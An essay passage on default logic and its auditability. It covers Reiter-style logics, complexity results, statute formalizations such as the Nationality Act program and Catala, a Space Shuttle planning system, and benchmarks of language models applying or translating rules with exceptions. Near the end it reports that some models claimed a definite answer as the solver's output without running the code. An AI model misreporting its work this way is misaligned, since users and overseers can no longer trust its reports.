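The four logics are Reiter's default logic, constrained default logic, justified default logic and *rational default logic*. Like constrained default logic, rational default logic checks a new justification together with everything already assumed, but it leaves the new conclusion out of the check.

| Logic | Sweater and swimsuit | Ferry and hotel |
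|---|---|---|
| Reiter's | one extension, with both | one extension, in which we cross |
| Constrained | two extensions, with one item in each | two extensions: we cross in one and book a hotel in the other |
| Rational | two extensions, with one item in each | one extension, in which we cross |
| Justified | one extension, with both | two extensions: we cross in one and book a hotel in the other |

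The defaults are the same in every row, but no two of the logics agree on both theories. A reader who knows the defaults but not which logic the author had in mind can't tell whether to expect a booking.

When there are several extensions or stable models, somebody also has to decide how to use them. A program that stops at the first stable model it finds is in effect reasoning credulously. If it prints only "AC203 is at gate 1", the reader can't tell that gate 2 was equally possible. It may not matter which gate the flight uses, but it would matter if the program were used to decide whether Nixon is a pacifist. Printing the number of stable models, or at least whether there is another one, would help.

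### How hard is it to check a conclusion?

Even if we know the rules, the vocabulary and the logic, we may not be able to check whether a conclusion follows. If the theory contains quantifiers, no procedure for Reiter's logic will eventually confirm every correct conclusion. If it contains only propositional letters, a program can always find the answer, but it may take a very long time.

According to Brewka and colleagues, deciding whether a propositional conclusion is in at least one extension is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and deciding whether it is in every extension is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Both classes are on the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, one level above NP-complete problems such as finding a stable model of a ground program. Roughly speaking, we have to search for the right set of defaults, and working out what follows from each candidate in classical logic may itself require a long search.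 Even if we could answer every classical question instantly, the remaining problem would be NP-complete in the first case and coNP-complete in the second.

Circumscription has the same two layers. To show that a conclusion doesn't follow, we have to find a model in which it is false, and then show that no smaller model exists.

An author can spare the auditor the search for defaults by listing her assumptions. Brewka and colleagues describe a test for such a list. The auditor selects the defaults whose justifications are all on the list, treats them as ordinary rules, and derives what follows from them and the facts. The list is acceptable if it contains exactly the justifications in the theory that these conclusions don't refute.

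Suppose that professors normally teach, that department chairs normally don't, and that Jones is both. The possible justifications are "teaches" and "doesn't teach". If the list contains only "teaches", we derive that Jones teaches, which refutes "doesn't teach" but not "teaches", so the list is acceptable. A list with only "doesn't teach" is acceptable for the same reason. An empty list isn't acceptable, because we can't refute either justification. A list with both isn't acceptable either, because we then derive a contradiction, which refutes both.

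An auditor has to check every default in the theory, even those unrelated to the conclusion being audited, because a single self-defeating default can leave the theory without an extension. Brewka and colleagues therefore think a general procedure that looks only at the defaults relevant to a question is probably infeasible. Such a procedure is possible for normal defaults, because they are semi-monotonic.

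It is much easier for a critic to refute a skeptical conclusion than for its author to prove it. A skeptical conclusion must hold in every extension, so the critic needs only one extension in which it fails, while the author has to show that there is none. If thirty people are both Quakers and Republicans, the two defaults about pacifism give 2³⁰ extensions, which is more than a billion. We don't need to list them here, because the thirty conflicts are independent and we can consider each person separately. When conflicts affect one another, there may be no such shortcut.

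These results describe the worst case, and an author can avoid some of the difficulty by writing simpler theories. But Brewka and colleagues say that restricting the formulas isn't enough, because the interactions between the defaults are a separate source of difficulty and need restricting too. They also say the extra complexity has a benefit, since default logic can express some knowledge in exponentially less space than classical logic. An auditor therefore has fewer lines to read but has to do more work to find out what they imply.

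### Finding the error afterwards

The complexity results support Hanks and McDermott's complaint that the consequences of a large theory are hard to foresee, since they show that more practice won't always make those consequences easy to work out. But Hanks and McDermott begin their paper with a reason for using logic anyway: its "rigid syntax forces one to be precise about what one is saying". They add that we then have to validate the axioms by comparing what follows from them with the conclusions that the reasoning ought to reach.

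That is how they found the mistake in the shooting theory. If McCarthy had built the persistence assumption into a program that worked forwards in time, instead of writing it down, the program would have predicted Fred's death correctly. Nobody would have noticed the mistake, because the order in which the program worked would have supplied the missing preference.

This is a good argument for writing defaults down, but it only supports the claim that we can find an error once somebody asks a question the theory gets wrong. It doesn't show that we can foresee what the defaults imply. Hanks and McDermott knew what the answer should be, and had only four axioms and three events to consider. With a thousand defaults, an auditor may not know which questions to ask, or may not have an independent opinion about the answers.

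The auditor can at least look for places where defaults might conflict. Brewka and colleagues note that two different extensions of a normal theory always contradict each other. So if the facts are consistent with the conclusions of all the defaults taken together, the theory has only one extension, and one consistency check is enough to show this. The default version of the shooting theory fails the check because the facts imply that either the wait or the shot was abnormal, so the auditor would have been warned before anyone asked about Fred. But the theory in which Tweety is a penguin and penguins don't fly also fails, although it has only one extension and gives the right answer. Any theory with a known exception to one of its defaults will fail in the same way, so in a large theory most of the warnings may be false alarms.

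## Have written defaults been checkable in real use?

Most of the theories so far have only a few rules, usually invented to illustrate a point. Statutes are a more realistic test because they contain many general rules with exceptions, and anyone checking a translation into defaults can compare it with the official text.

### The abandoned infant

The British Nationality Act 1981 sets out who is a British citizen. In July and August 1983 a student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of its 73 pages into Prolog rules without help from a legal expert. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) puts the total at about 500 rules, of which about 150 were running on a small microcomputer by December 1983.

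The program handles most exceptions by negation as failure. Under section 11(1), for example, certain people became citizens on the day the act came into force, unless section 11(2) excluded them. The rule for 11(1) therefore ends with the condition that 11(2) does not prevent the person from becoming a citizen. This is reasonable if the program includes all the exclusions, but Sergot and colleagues warn that it is "notoriously difficult" in law to find every provision that might affect a case.

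Section 1(2) caused more trouble. A child born in the United Kingdom after the act came into force is a citizen if, at the time of birth, one of the parents was a citizen or had settled in the country. A newborn found abandoned there counts as meeting these conditions "unless the contrary is shown". Leaving out the dates, we can write this with strong negation:

> citizen(X) ← found_abandoned(X), not ~born_in_uk(X), not ~qualifying_parent(X)

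If the parents are unknown, nobody can show that neither of them qualifies, so the law itself makes the child a citizen by default.

Sadri's rules had no strong negation, so she needed another way to express "neither parent qualifies". The obvious one is to use negation as failure again:

> ~qualifying_parent(X) ← not qualifying_parent(X)

This is the closed-world rule that we used for the flight table. If the parents are unknown, we can't derive that one of them qualifies, so we derive that neither does and that the child is *not* a citizen, which is the opposite of the intended result. The second rule would give the right answer for a child whose parents' details are all on record, but it fails for exactly the children that section 1(2) is meant to protect.

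Sergot and colleagues avoided this by requiring positive evidence. To show that neither parent qualifies, the program must first have the names of both, then establish that each was neither a citizen nor settled. Writing rules for every way of not being a citizen would have taken too long, so the program prompts the user instead. The researchers didn't find this entirely satisfactory, but it gives the right result when a parent is unknown.

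Writing the default down also revealed a gap in the act. If the parents turn up later and neither qualifies, we have to withdraw the conclusion that the child is a citizen. The act has no provision for this, and Sergot and colleagues suspected that its drafters hadn't thought of it.

A user who wants to check an answer can type "how". If the program has concluded that Peter is a citizen, it displays the rule it used and the conditions it established, and the user can then ask about any of those conditions. One is that Peter hasn't ceased to be a citizen. In the sample dialogue, this depends on the user's statements that Peter never renounced his citizenship and was never deprived of it.

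The rules themselves are much harder to check. Sadri often had to revise earlier rules when she reached a later section. For example, a child can become legitimate if the parents marry, and before that the father doesn't count as a parent under the act, so every rule that used "parent" needed a date for it. Once there were hundreds of rules, it was "largely a matter of luck" whether a change was easy. Sergot and colleagues tried the program on a limited number of real and hypothetical people, and showed it to Home Office officials who had helped to draft the act. The officials pointed out that such a program could help with drafting, but watching a demonstration is very different from reviewing 500 rules. An outside assessment, COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022), describes the program as a proof of concept, which seems fair.

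### Are statutes default theories?

Sergot and colleagues chose Prolog because it suited the task, and they didn't claim it was the only formalism that would work. The law professor Sarah Lawsky goes further in *A Logic for Statutes* (2018). She argues that even after lawyers have settled what a statute's words mean, at least some of the remaining reasoning is defeasible, and that default logic models it better than standard logic does.

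One of her examples is section 163(h) of the US tax code, which concerns interest payments. Interest is generally deductible, personal interest generally isn't, and home mortgage interest is an exception to that exception. In classical logic, we would have to write both levels of exception into the first rule. With ranked defaults, each rule can stay in its own sentence, as in the statute. This makes the translation easier to check, because a lawyer can compare one sentence with one default.

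Reviewers in the law journal Jotwell objected that a complex statute can't be reduced to rules. This is a good objection to the idea that a program could replace legal judgment, but Lawsky's claim is narrower, since she begins after the ambiguities have been resolved. The defaults can therefore be only as good as the lawyer's reading of the statute. The nationality program leaves such questions open. For instance, it outputs that Peter is a citizen if he is "of good character", without deciding whether he is.

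In *Towards Formalizing Statute Law as Default Logic through Automatic Semantic Parsing*, Pertierra, Lawsky and colleagues proposed that drafters first extend and check a logical version of the existing law, then translate the result into English. In *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations*, Lawsky (2024) considers formal versions of tax law realistic now, partly because of language models, and says one use for these versions is to test statutes for consistency.

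### A rule and its exception in code

Catala is a programming language built on Lawsky's idea. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, introduce it with section 121 of the US tax code, under which people who sell their main home don't have to pay income tax on the profit, up to a limit. The limit is generally $250,000, but a later paragraph raises it to $500,000 for some married couples. Slightly simplified, the code is

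```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000

exception definition gain_cap
  under condition paragraph_A_applies
  consequence equals $500,000
```

A separate rule defines the condition. The couple must file a joint return, at least one must have owned the home long enough, and both must have lived there long enough. Neither can have used the exemption for another sale in the previous two years.

Catala uses the general definition if no exception applies, and the exception if exactly one does. If two apply and neither has priority over the other, the program stops and reports where both definitions are. This also happens if we leave out the word "exception", because the couple then has two limits and nothing determines which to use.

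In Reiter's logic, a conflict like this usually gives two extensions. Catala treats it as an error, made either by the programmer or by the people who wrote the law. Marks (2026), in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, a review of Lawsky's more recent work on inconsistencies in legal languages, notes that the tax code does have overlapping provisions, as well as gaps. A program that chose between two such provisions without telling anyone would be deciding a legal question, so stopping seems better. Catala stops even if both exceptions give the same amount, so it never draws a floating conclusion.

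The drawback is that the conflict appears only when the program runs. Catala accepts a file containing two exceptions that can both apply, and the file works until someone enters a case that meets both conditions. An auditor still has to think of such a case to find the conflict before a taxpayer does.

Catala does rule out some of the other anomalies. Its compiler rejects circular definitions, so we couldn't write the three defaults about Ann, Bob and Carl coming to dinner. Its designers started with a more general version, in which the program worked out priorities between exceptions as it ran. They found this "nearly impossible to explain" and unnecessary for statutes, so programmers now fix the priorities in the program's text. Restricting how defaults can interact makes their effects easier to foresee, and Catala seems to lose little that is needed to express the law.

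Some assumptions are still easy to miss. In Catala, a condition is false unless a rule makes it true, because the language's designers think statutes work this way. Suppose a clerk forgets to enter one of the periods during which a taxpayer lived in her home. The program will add up the others and may conclude that she doesn't qualify. It would stop with an error if the whole record were missing, but it can't detect a missing period.

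### Lawyers and programmers at one screen

Catala is meant to replace programs like the one that calculates French income tax. A French article also called *Catala* (2022) quotes an expression from that program. Only the person who wrote the expression could say which article of law it represents. In a Catala file, each paragraph of the law comes immediately before its code, so a reader can trace a rule to its source.

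Merigoux and colleagues expect a programmer to write this code while a lawyer watches and reviews it. In the French agencies they studied, the legal department instead describes the law in ordinary language, and programmers work from that description, often without looking at the statute. The description is often unclear, and the programmers they interviewed spent hours on the phone asking lawyers what it meant.

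Working together was slow but thorough. In four sessions of two hours each, they coded about 15% of section 121. They had to settle questions that a reader of the statute could easily pass over. For example, does "two years" mean 730 days? (It does, under a separate regulation.) Do the two years of owning a home have to be the same two years as those of living in it? (They don't.)

They also coded the whole calculation of French family benefits, which involves 27 articles of the Social Security Code. The program is about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law. It agreed with the government's online simulator on their test cases. The simulator didn't cover children in the custody of social services, so they read the source code behind it, which belongs to a project called OpenFisca, and found a mistake in a different rule. OpenFisca had left out an exception that exempts families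 with one child in France's overseas territories from the income cap. The project corrected the mistake after they reported it.

Their tests hadn't revealed the missing exception, presumably because none of them involved such a family. This suggests that if two groups translate a law separately, an auditor who doesn't know which questions to ask can concentrate on the places where they disagree. She would still miss any mistake that both groups made.

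### Stuck valves on the Space Shuttle

We can compare defaults about an engineering system with the machine itself. *An A-Prolog Decision Support System for the Space Shuttle* (Nogueira, Balduccini and colleagues, 2001) describes a program for flight controllers, written in a language for answer set programming. The program covers the system of small jets that manoeuvred the Shuttle in space. *Answer Set Based Design of Knowledge Systems* (Balduccini, Gelfond and Nogueira) reports that the jet system had 12 tanks, 44 jets, 66 valves, 33 switches and about 160 computer commands.

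Astronauts normally looked up the switch settings for a manoeuvre in a manual. If a switch was stuck or a valve leaked, those settings might not work, and ground controllers had to find others. The program could find a new sequence of actions, or check one that a controller had worked out by hand.

It is surprisingly short. There are about 40 rules for the plumbing, 36 for the valves, 50 for electrical circuits and 20 for planning, plus descriptions of the individual components. With simpler notation than theirs, one of the rules is

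> position(Switch, S, T+1) ← flip(Switch, S, T), not stuck(Switch)

Balduccini and colleagues wrote a rule that a switch moves when someone flips it, unless the program can derive that the switch is stuck. They mention that programmers more commonly write ~stuck in such a rule and state separately that any switch not known to be stuck is working. They used "not" directly in the rule because it was faster. As a result, an auditor who doubts that all the stuck switches are on record can't remove the assumption by deleting a single line.

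They tested the program on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each with between 3 and 17 faults. It took about 11 seconds on average and exceeded NASA's 20-minute limit in only two cases. In 976 cases it found no plan of ten steps or fewer. A longer plan might still work in those cases, and the program can also miss a few unusual plans that depend on connections between the Shuttle's subsystems, so a controller shouldn't conclude that no plan exists.

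These tests show that the program was fast enough, but not that its rules described the Shuttle correctly. Balduccini and Gelfond explain in *Model-Based Reasoning for Complex Flight Systems* that a program can be proved to implement a set of causal laws correctly, but only Shuttle experts can tell whether the laws are right. The developers made this easier by dividing the rules into modules and testing each largely on its own. But two correct modules may be incorrect when combined, because one may supply a fact whose absence the other relied on. A theorem could be used to check for this problem, and Balduccini and Gelfond were still working on a proof for the complete system.

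Nogueira (2005) reports in *Building knowledge systems in A-Prolog* that United Space Alliance, the company that oversaw the Shuttle's operation, had the program. This suggests that the company took it seriously, but doesn't show whether a controller ever relied on it during a flight.

### Can readers find a mistake?

If only experts can tell whether the rules are right, those experts have to be able to read the rules. Merigoux and colleagues tested this with 18 law graduate students in Paris, none of whom had programmed before. The students heard a presentation about the project and a short explanation of the first paragraph of section 121. They then had ten minutes to read the code for that paragraph and answer five questions. After discussing the code for 15 minutes with the people who wrote it, they answered the same questions again.

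The students' answers became much more positive after the discussion, and most reported that they could follow the code. The last question was whether they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says and nothing more. It didn't, because the authors had deliberately reversed an inequality sign. In the second round, seven students answered yes, and only two of them had spotted the mistake.

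Merigoux and colleagues call this "very encouraging" for people with two hours of training. I find it impressive that anyone with so little training found the bug, but worrying that five students were willing to certify faulty code. The students who declined to certify it may have been the better auditors. The authors plausibly attribute the many negative answers to the students' unfamiliarity with American tax law.

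The study isn't adequate evidence that people can check written defaults, and its authors acknowledge that it lacks scientific rigour. The sample was small, the students came from a course taught by a friend of the project, and the authors themselves decided which written answers counted as positive. No comparison group read the same rules in an ordinary programming language.

A more basic problem is that the students read only the code for the first paragraph, which doesn't contain the word "exception". The planted mistake was an ordinary programming error that they could have found without understanding defaults. A better test would give lawyers a statute they know, translated into a general rule with two exceptions, and ask them what happens to someone who meets the conditions for both.

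## Can language models apply defaults that are stated to them?

A solver applies a written default exactly as its definition requires. People now also give written rules to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which generate text from learned patterns. A model might read that birds normally fly and penguins don't, and still conclude that a penguin flies. An auditor who found the default in the model's instructions therefore couldn't tell from them whether the model had applied it.

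### One step from the premises

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked 28 models whether a conclusion follows from a few stated premises. They wrote 20 examples for each of 20 patterns of inference, including the ones about Tweety, Nixon and penguins. A matching set used invented words ("Zarpies live in the ocean", "Sue is a zarpie"), so that a model couldn't rely on what it already knew about birds. On the 15 patterns that experts agree about, Claude 3 Opus answered 96.5% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0%. Seven models did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

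The same models did much worse when the question changed from "can we reasonably infer" to "does it deductively follow". The correct answer to the second question is no, because "cats are cute" allows for exceptions. On the simplest pattern, the one about Tweety, the models averaged 80.5% on the first question and 25.1% on the second, and those that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. Some of the high scores on the first question may therefore come from reading "birds fly" as "all birds fly", or from a tendency to answer yes.

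Asking a model to reason step by step before answering often made it less accurate. Models that had scored above 75% dropped by an average of 11 points. Some of the written reasoning treated a single exception as refuting the general rule, and some accepted only strict deduction, which the question didn't require. The models all date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

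### Does new evidence change the answer?

These questions present all the premises at once, so they don't test whether a model withdraws a conclusion it has already drawn. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) generated 900 conversations that use invented names and present the facts one at a time. A simple conversation in this style might begin with the rule that kitylus normally glow and the fact that Deraw is a kitylu. The model has to say whether Deraw glows (yes, no or unknown) and answer again after each new fact. In the conversations about defaults, it also has to say whether each new fact strengthens the claim, weakens it or has no effect. A program works out the correct answers from a formal theory of inheritance.

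Sadhu and colleagues looked at cases where a model had just answered yes. They compared its accuracy after a fact that supported the claim with its accuracy after a fact that defeated it, and called the difference the *bias gap*. GPT-5.1 was right about 97% of the time after a supporting fact and 3.5% of the time after a defeating one. The gaps for some of the models, in percentage points, were:

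| Model | Defaults | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, without extended thinking | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B, with extended thinking | 1 | 7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 |

They describe this as confirmation bias, the human tendency to accept evidence that supports one's beliefs and resist evidence against them. But a program that always repeated its last answer would have a gap of 100 points without weighing any evidence. The gap shows that a model doesn't revise its answer. We need the other question to find out whether it registered the evidence.

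GPT-5-mini classified 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the claim, but gave the correct new answer for only 20.3% of them. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. The word "weaken" may explain part of the gap, because in ordinary English evidence can weaken a claim that we still accept. Even so, a user who saw only the classification would think the model had taken the exception into account.

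The classification also depends on the order of the questions. Gemma-4-31B classified 97.0% of the defeating facts as weakening when it first answered whether the claim held, but only 26.4% when Sadhu and colleagues asked for the classification first.

Extended thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, almost removed the gap for Qwen3-32B. Kirkpatrick and Sterken usually found the opposite with older models. But GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before answering, still had a gap of 67 points on defaults, and the study included no other models that do this.

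### Finding out what defeated a conclusion

Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026), in *ArgGYM*, tested longer chains of reasoning with 1,440 problems in structured argumentation, which is a different formalism from Reiter's logic. In the version they use, ASPIC+, we build arguments from premises and rules, some of which are defeasible. One argument can rebut or undercut another, as in Pollock's theory, or deny one of its premises. Preferences between rules and premises help determine which attacks succeed. A program computes which conclusions survive, so it can check a model's answer exactly.

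The best of the 18 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% of the problems. It scored only 57.5% when it had to explain why a claim failed, by identifying where the support for the claim breaks down and which arguments are responsible. With partial credit it scored 93.6% on this task, so its wrong diagnoses were usually mostly right. Even small mistakes would matter to an auditor, who needs similar explanations, because a diagnosis that omits one defeater can leave her thinking that a conclusion would be safe once she had dealt with the others.

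The study leaves out OpenAI's proprietary models and Claude. Nearly all the problems use symbols instead of ordinary sentences, so the results don't show how well a model would handle the same rules in English.

Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by rewarding answers that the program accepted. On new problems its success rate rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. Most of the improvement came on tasks where the model had to change a theory to get a required result, such as adding an argument that defeats a given claim. Its success rate rose from 24.4% to 80.0% on those tasks, and from 16.4% to 26.6% on tasks that mostly involved analysing a given theory.

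The training helped only slightly on other tests of defeasible reasoning. Scores rose by one or two points on three of them, although the model had already scored above 92% on two of these. On Belief-R, which tests whether a model revises an earlier conclusion, the score went from 49.9% to 49.6%, and the model almost never revised a conclusion when it needed to, before or after training. It also did slightly worse after training on a set of nonmonotonic questions from LogicBench. This was a single training run on one small model, so a larger model or a different reward might give better results.

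### Can a model write the exceptions?

We can also ask a model to say which cases are exceptions to a default. Batzoglou (2026), in *ABD*, gave models a rule with an abnormality predicate and several "worlds" of about ten objects each, in which some objects break the rule. The model had to write one definition of "abnormal" that made the rule true in every world. Calling everything abnormal would achieve this, so Batzoglou also counted how many more exceptions the definition produced than the rule required. The task resembles circumscription, except that the definition must be a formula we can read and apply to new cases.

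Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a definition that worked in all the given worlds for 98.8% of 600 problems, but only 62.2% of its definitions also worked in new worlds of the same kind. GPT-5.4's definitions averaged 0.42 more exceptions per world than the smallest possible number, compared with 1.05 for Claude's. But they were more than four times as long, and only 24.8% worked in new worlds. Many of them seem to have described the particular objects that broke the rule, like a definition of flightless birds that lists the penguins at one zoo, so checking them only against the given worlds would not reveal the problem.

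### Leaving the conclusions to a solver

If a model is unreliable at applying rules, we can have it translate a text into formal rules and leave the reasoning to a solver. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, argue for this in decisions about eligibility, where an exception to a requirement may have its own exception. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right answer in 61 of 68 cases under an invented statute about spacecraft certification. In each of the other seven, it rejected an eligible applicant. It never answered any of those seven correctly in ten runs of each. A more detailed prompt reduced the wrong rejections to four, but added 20 wrong approvals.

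By April, the model of the same name had improved and was making mistakes in only about 1.5% of the cases, but someone who had tested it in March would not have known that its behaviour had changed. A solver's rules stay the same until somebody edits them, and any errors in them can be found.

Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, the company that develops the system they recommend. Their solver gave the expected answer in all 225 of their cases, but those answers come from formal versions of the same rules, so this shows only that the solver applies its rules consistently. Better evidence is that the system was more accurate than each of three leading models on 949 cases from LegalBench, an independent collection of legal tasks.

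Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DeonticBench*, found that a solver sometimes helps and sometimes makes things worse. Models had to write a new Prolog program for each case from the text of the rules, or else answer directly. These are the percentages of correct answers on the cases selected as hardest:

| Task and model | Direct answer | Prolog, no sample programs | Prolog, with sample programs |
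|---|---|---|---|
| US federal tax, o3 | 33.5 | 44.4 | 15.2 |
| US federal tax, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2 | 21.9 | 21.6 |
| Airline baggage fees, o3 | 37.8 | 18.5 | 90.8 |
| Airline baggage fees, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 85.8 |

The 44.4% was the best tax result from any of the main models. There were only 35 hard tax cases, so these figures could easily be off by 15 points. The differences for baggage fees are much too large to be explained by that kind of error. A few sample programs made the solver far better than direct answers on baggage fees, but they didn't help these two models with tax.

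### Is the translation right?

When a program doesn't run, we at least know that something is wrong. *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites an earlier finding that such failures made up 52.9% of the errors of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on one set of questions. They still occur, and *Know Your Limits* (2026) reports errors in about 25.5% of the solver code that Claude, the best of the models tested, wrote for legal problems. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites a study in which 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote from French tax law had valid syntax, but that figure doesn't measure whether the code matched the law. In Dou and colleagues' tests, many programs ran but gave the wrong answer.

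One way to reduce such errors is to give the model less to do. *Bridging Natural Language and ASP* (2025) describes a system that translates logic puzzles from English into answer set programs. The system gives the language model a series of narrow tasks and uses a separate parser to extract the meaning of sentences. It can't yet handle comparisons between numbers, so it is still far from being able to translate a tax code.

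*From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of models with experts on rules with exceptions. The models translated part of an Australian code, which covers how telephone companies handle complaints, into a defeasible logic with obligations and permissions. Experts had written 52 rules for the same text. After training on other parts of the code, GPT-4o produced 45 rules. Of these, 36 (80%) matched an expert's rule in both conditions and conclusion, which covered 69% of the experts' rules.

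Some of the mistakes are hard to see in the translation. Under the code, a company may close a complaint only if the customer consents or the company has complied with certain other clauses. One translation included a permission for each of these cases but left out the general rule that the company must not close a complaint. A reader who checks each translated rule against the code may approve them all, because each one is correct, even though no rule forbids closing a complaint.

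The models also mishandled references between clauses. They introduced a suitable condition for "the company has complied with clause (c)", but didn't use it when they translated clause (c), so no rule could establish it. If another rule contained "not" in front of this condition, that rule would always treat the company as not having complied, just as the boarding program let a passenger with an unpaid bill onto the flight because of a misspelling.

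A model may also add assumptions that aren't in the text. *Know Your Limits* describes invented axioms about which obligations survive the end of an agreement. These are easier to catch than omissions, because a reader can look for the sentence each rule came from. The paper also describes models that reported a definite answer as the solver's output without running the code. Running it gave "neutral", meaning that neither the claim nor its negation followed. The reader therefore needs to see the solver's own output.

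People who don't read formal rules need a version in ordinary language that distinguishes the two kinds of negation. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025) includes instructions for translating rules into English this way, using "there is no evidence that" for negation as failure and "is explicitly false" for strong negation. With this wording, a reader of the railway crossing rules could tell whether the driver needs evidence that no train is coming. But if a model writes both the rules and the English version, it may repeat its own misunderstanding, so testing the rules on cases with known answers is a safer check.

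Comparing a translation with an expert's is hard because experts differ too. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. Only about 3% of their rules agreed in meaning when they worked independently, and between 26% and 53% did after they had settled on a shared vocabulary. GPT-4o's 69% is higher but can't be compared directly with these figures, because the texts were different and its training examples came from the same set of expert translations that Horner and colleagues used to judge it.

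A disagreement may also result from an expert's mistake. One clause in the complaints code requires a company to explain how it sets priorities if a customer is unhappy with the timeframes or asks for urgent treatment. The experts' rules covered only the first case. Some models wrote rules for both, and the scoring method counted the extra rules as errors.
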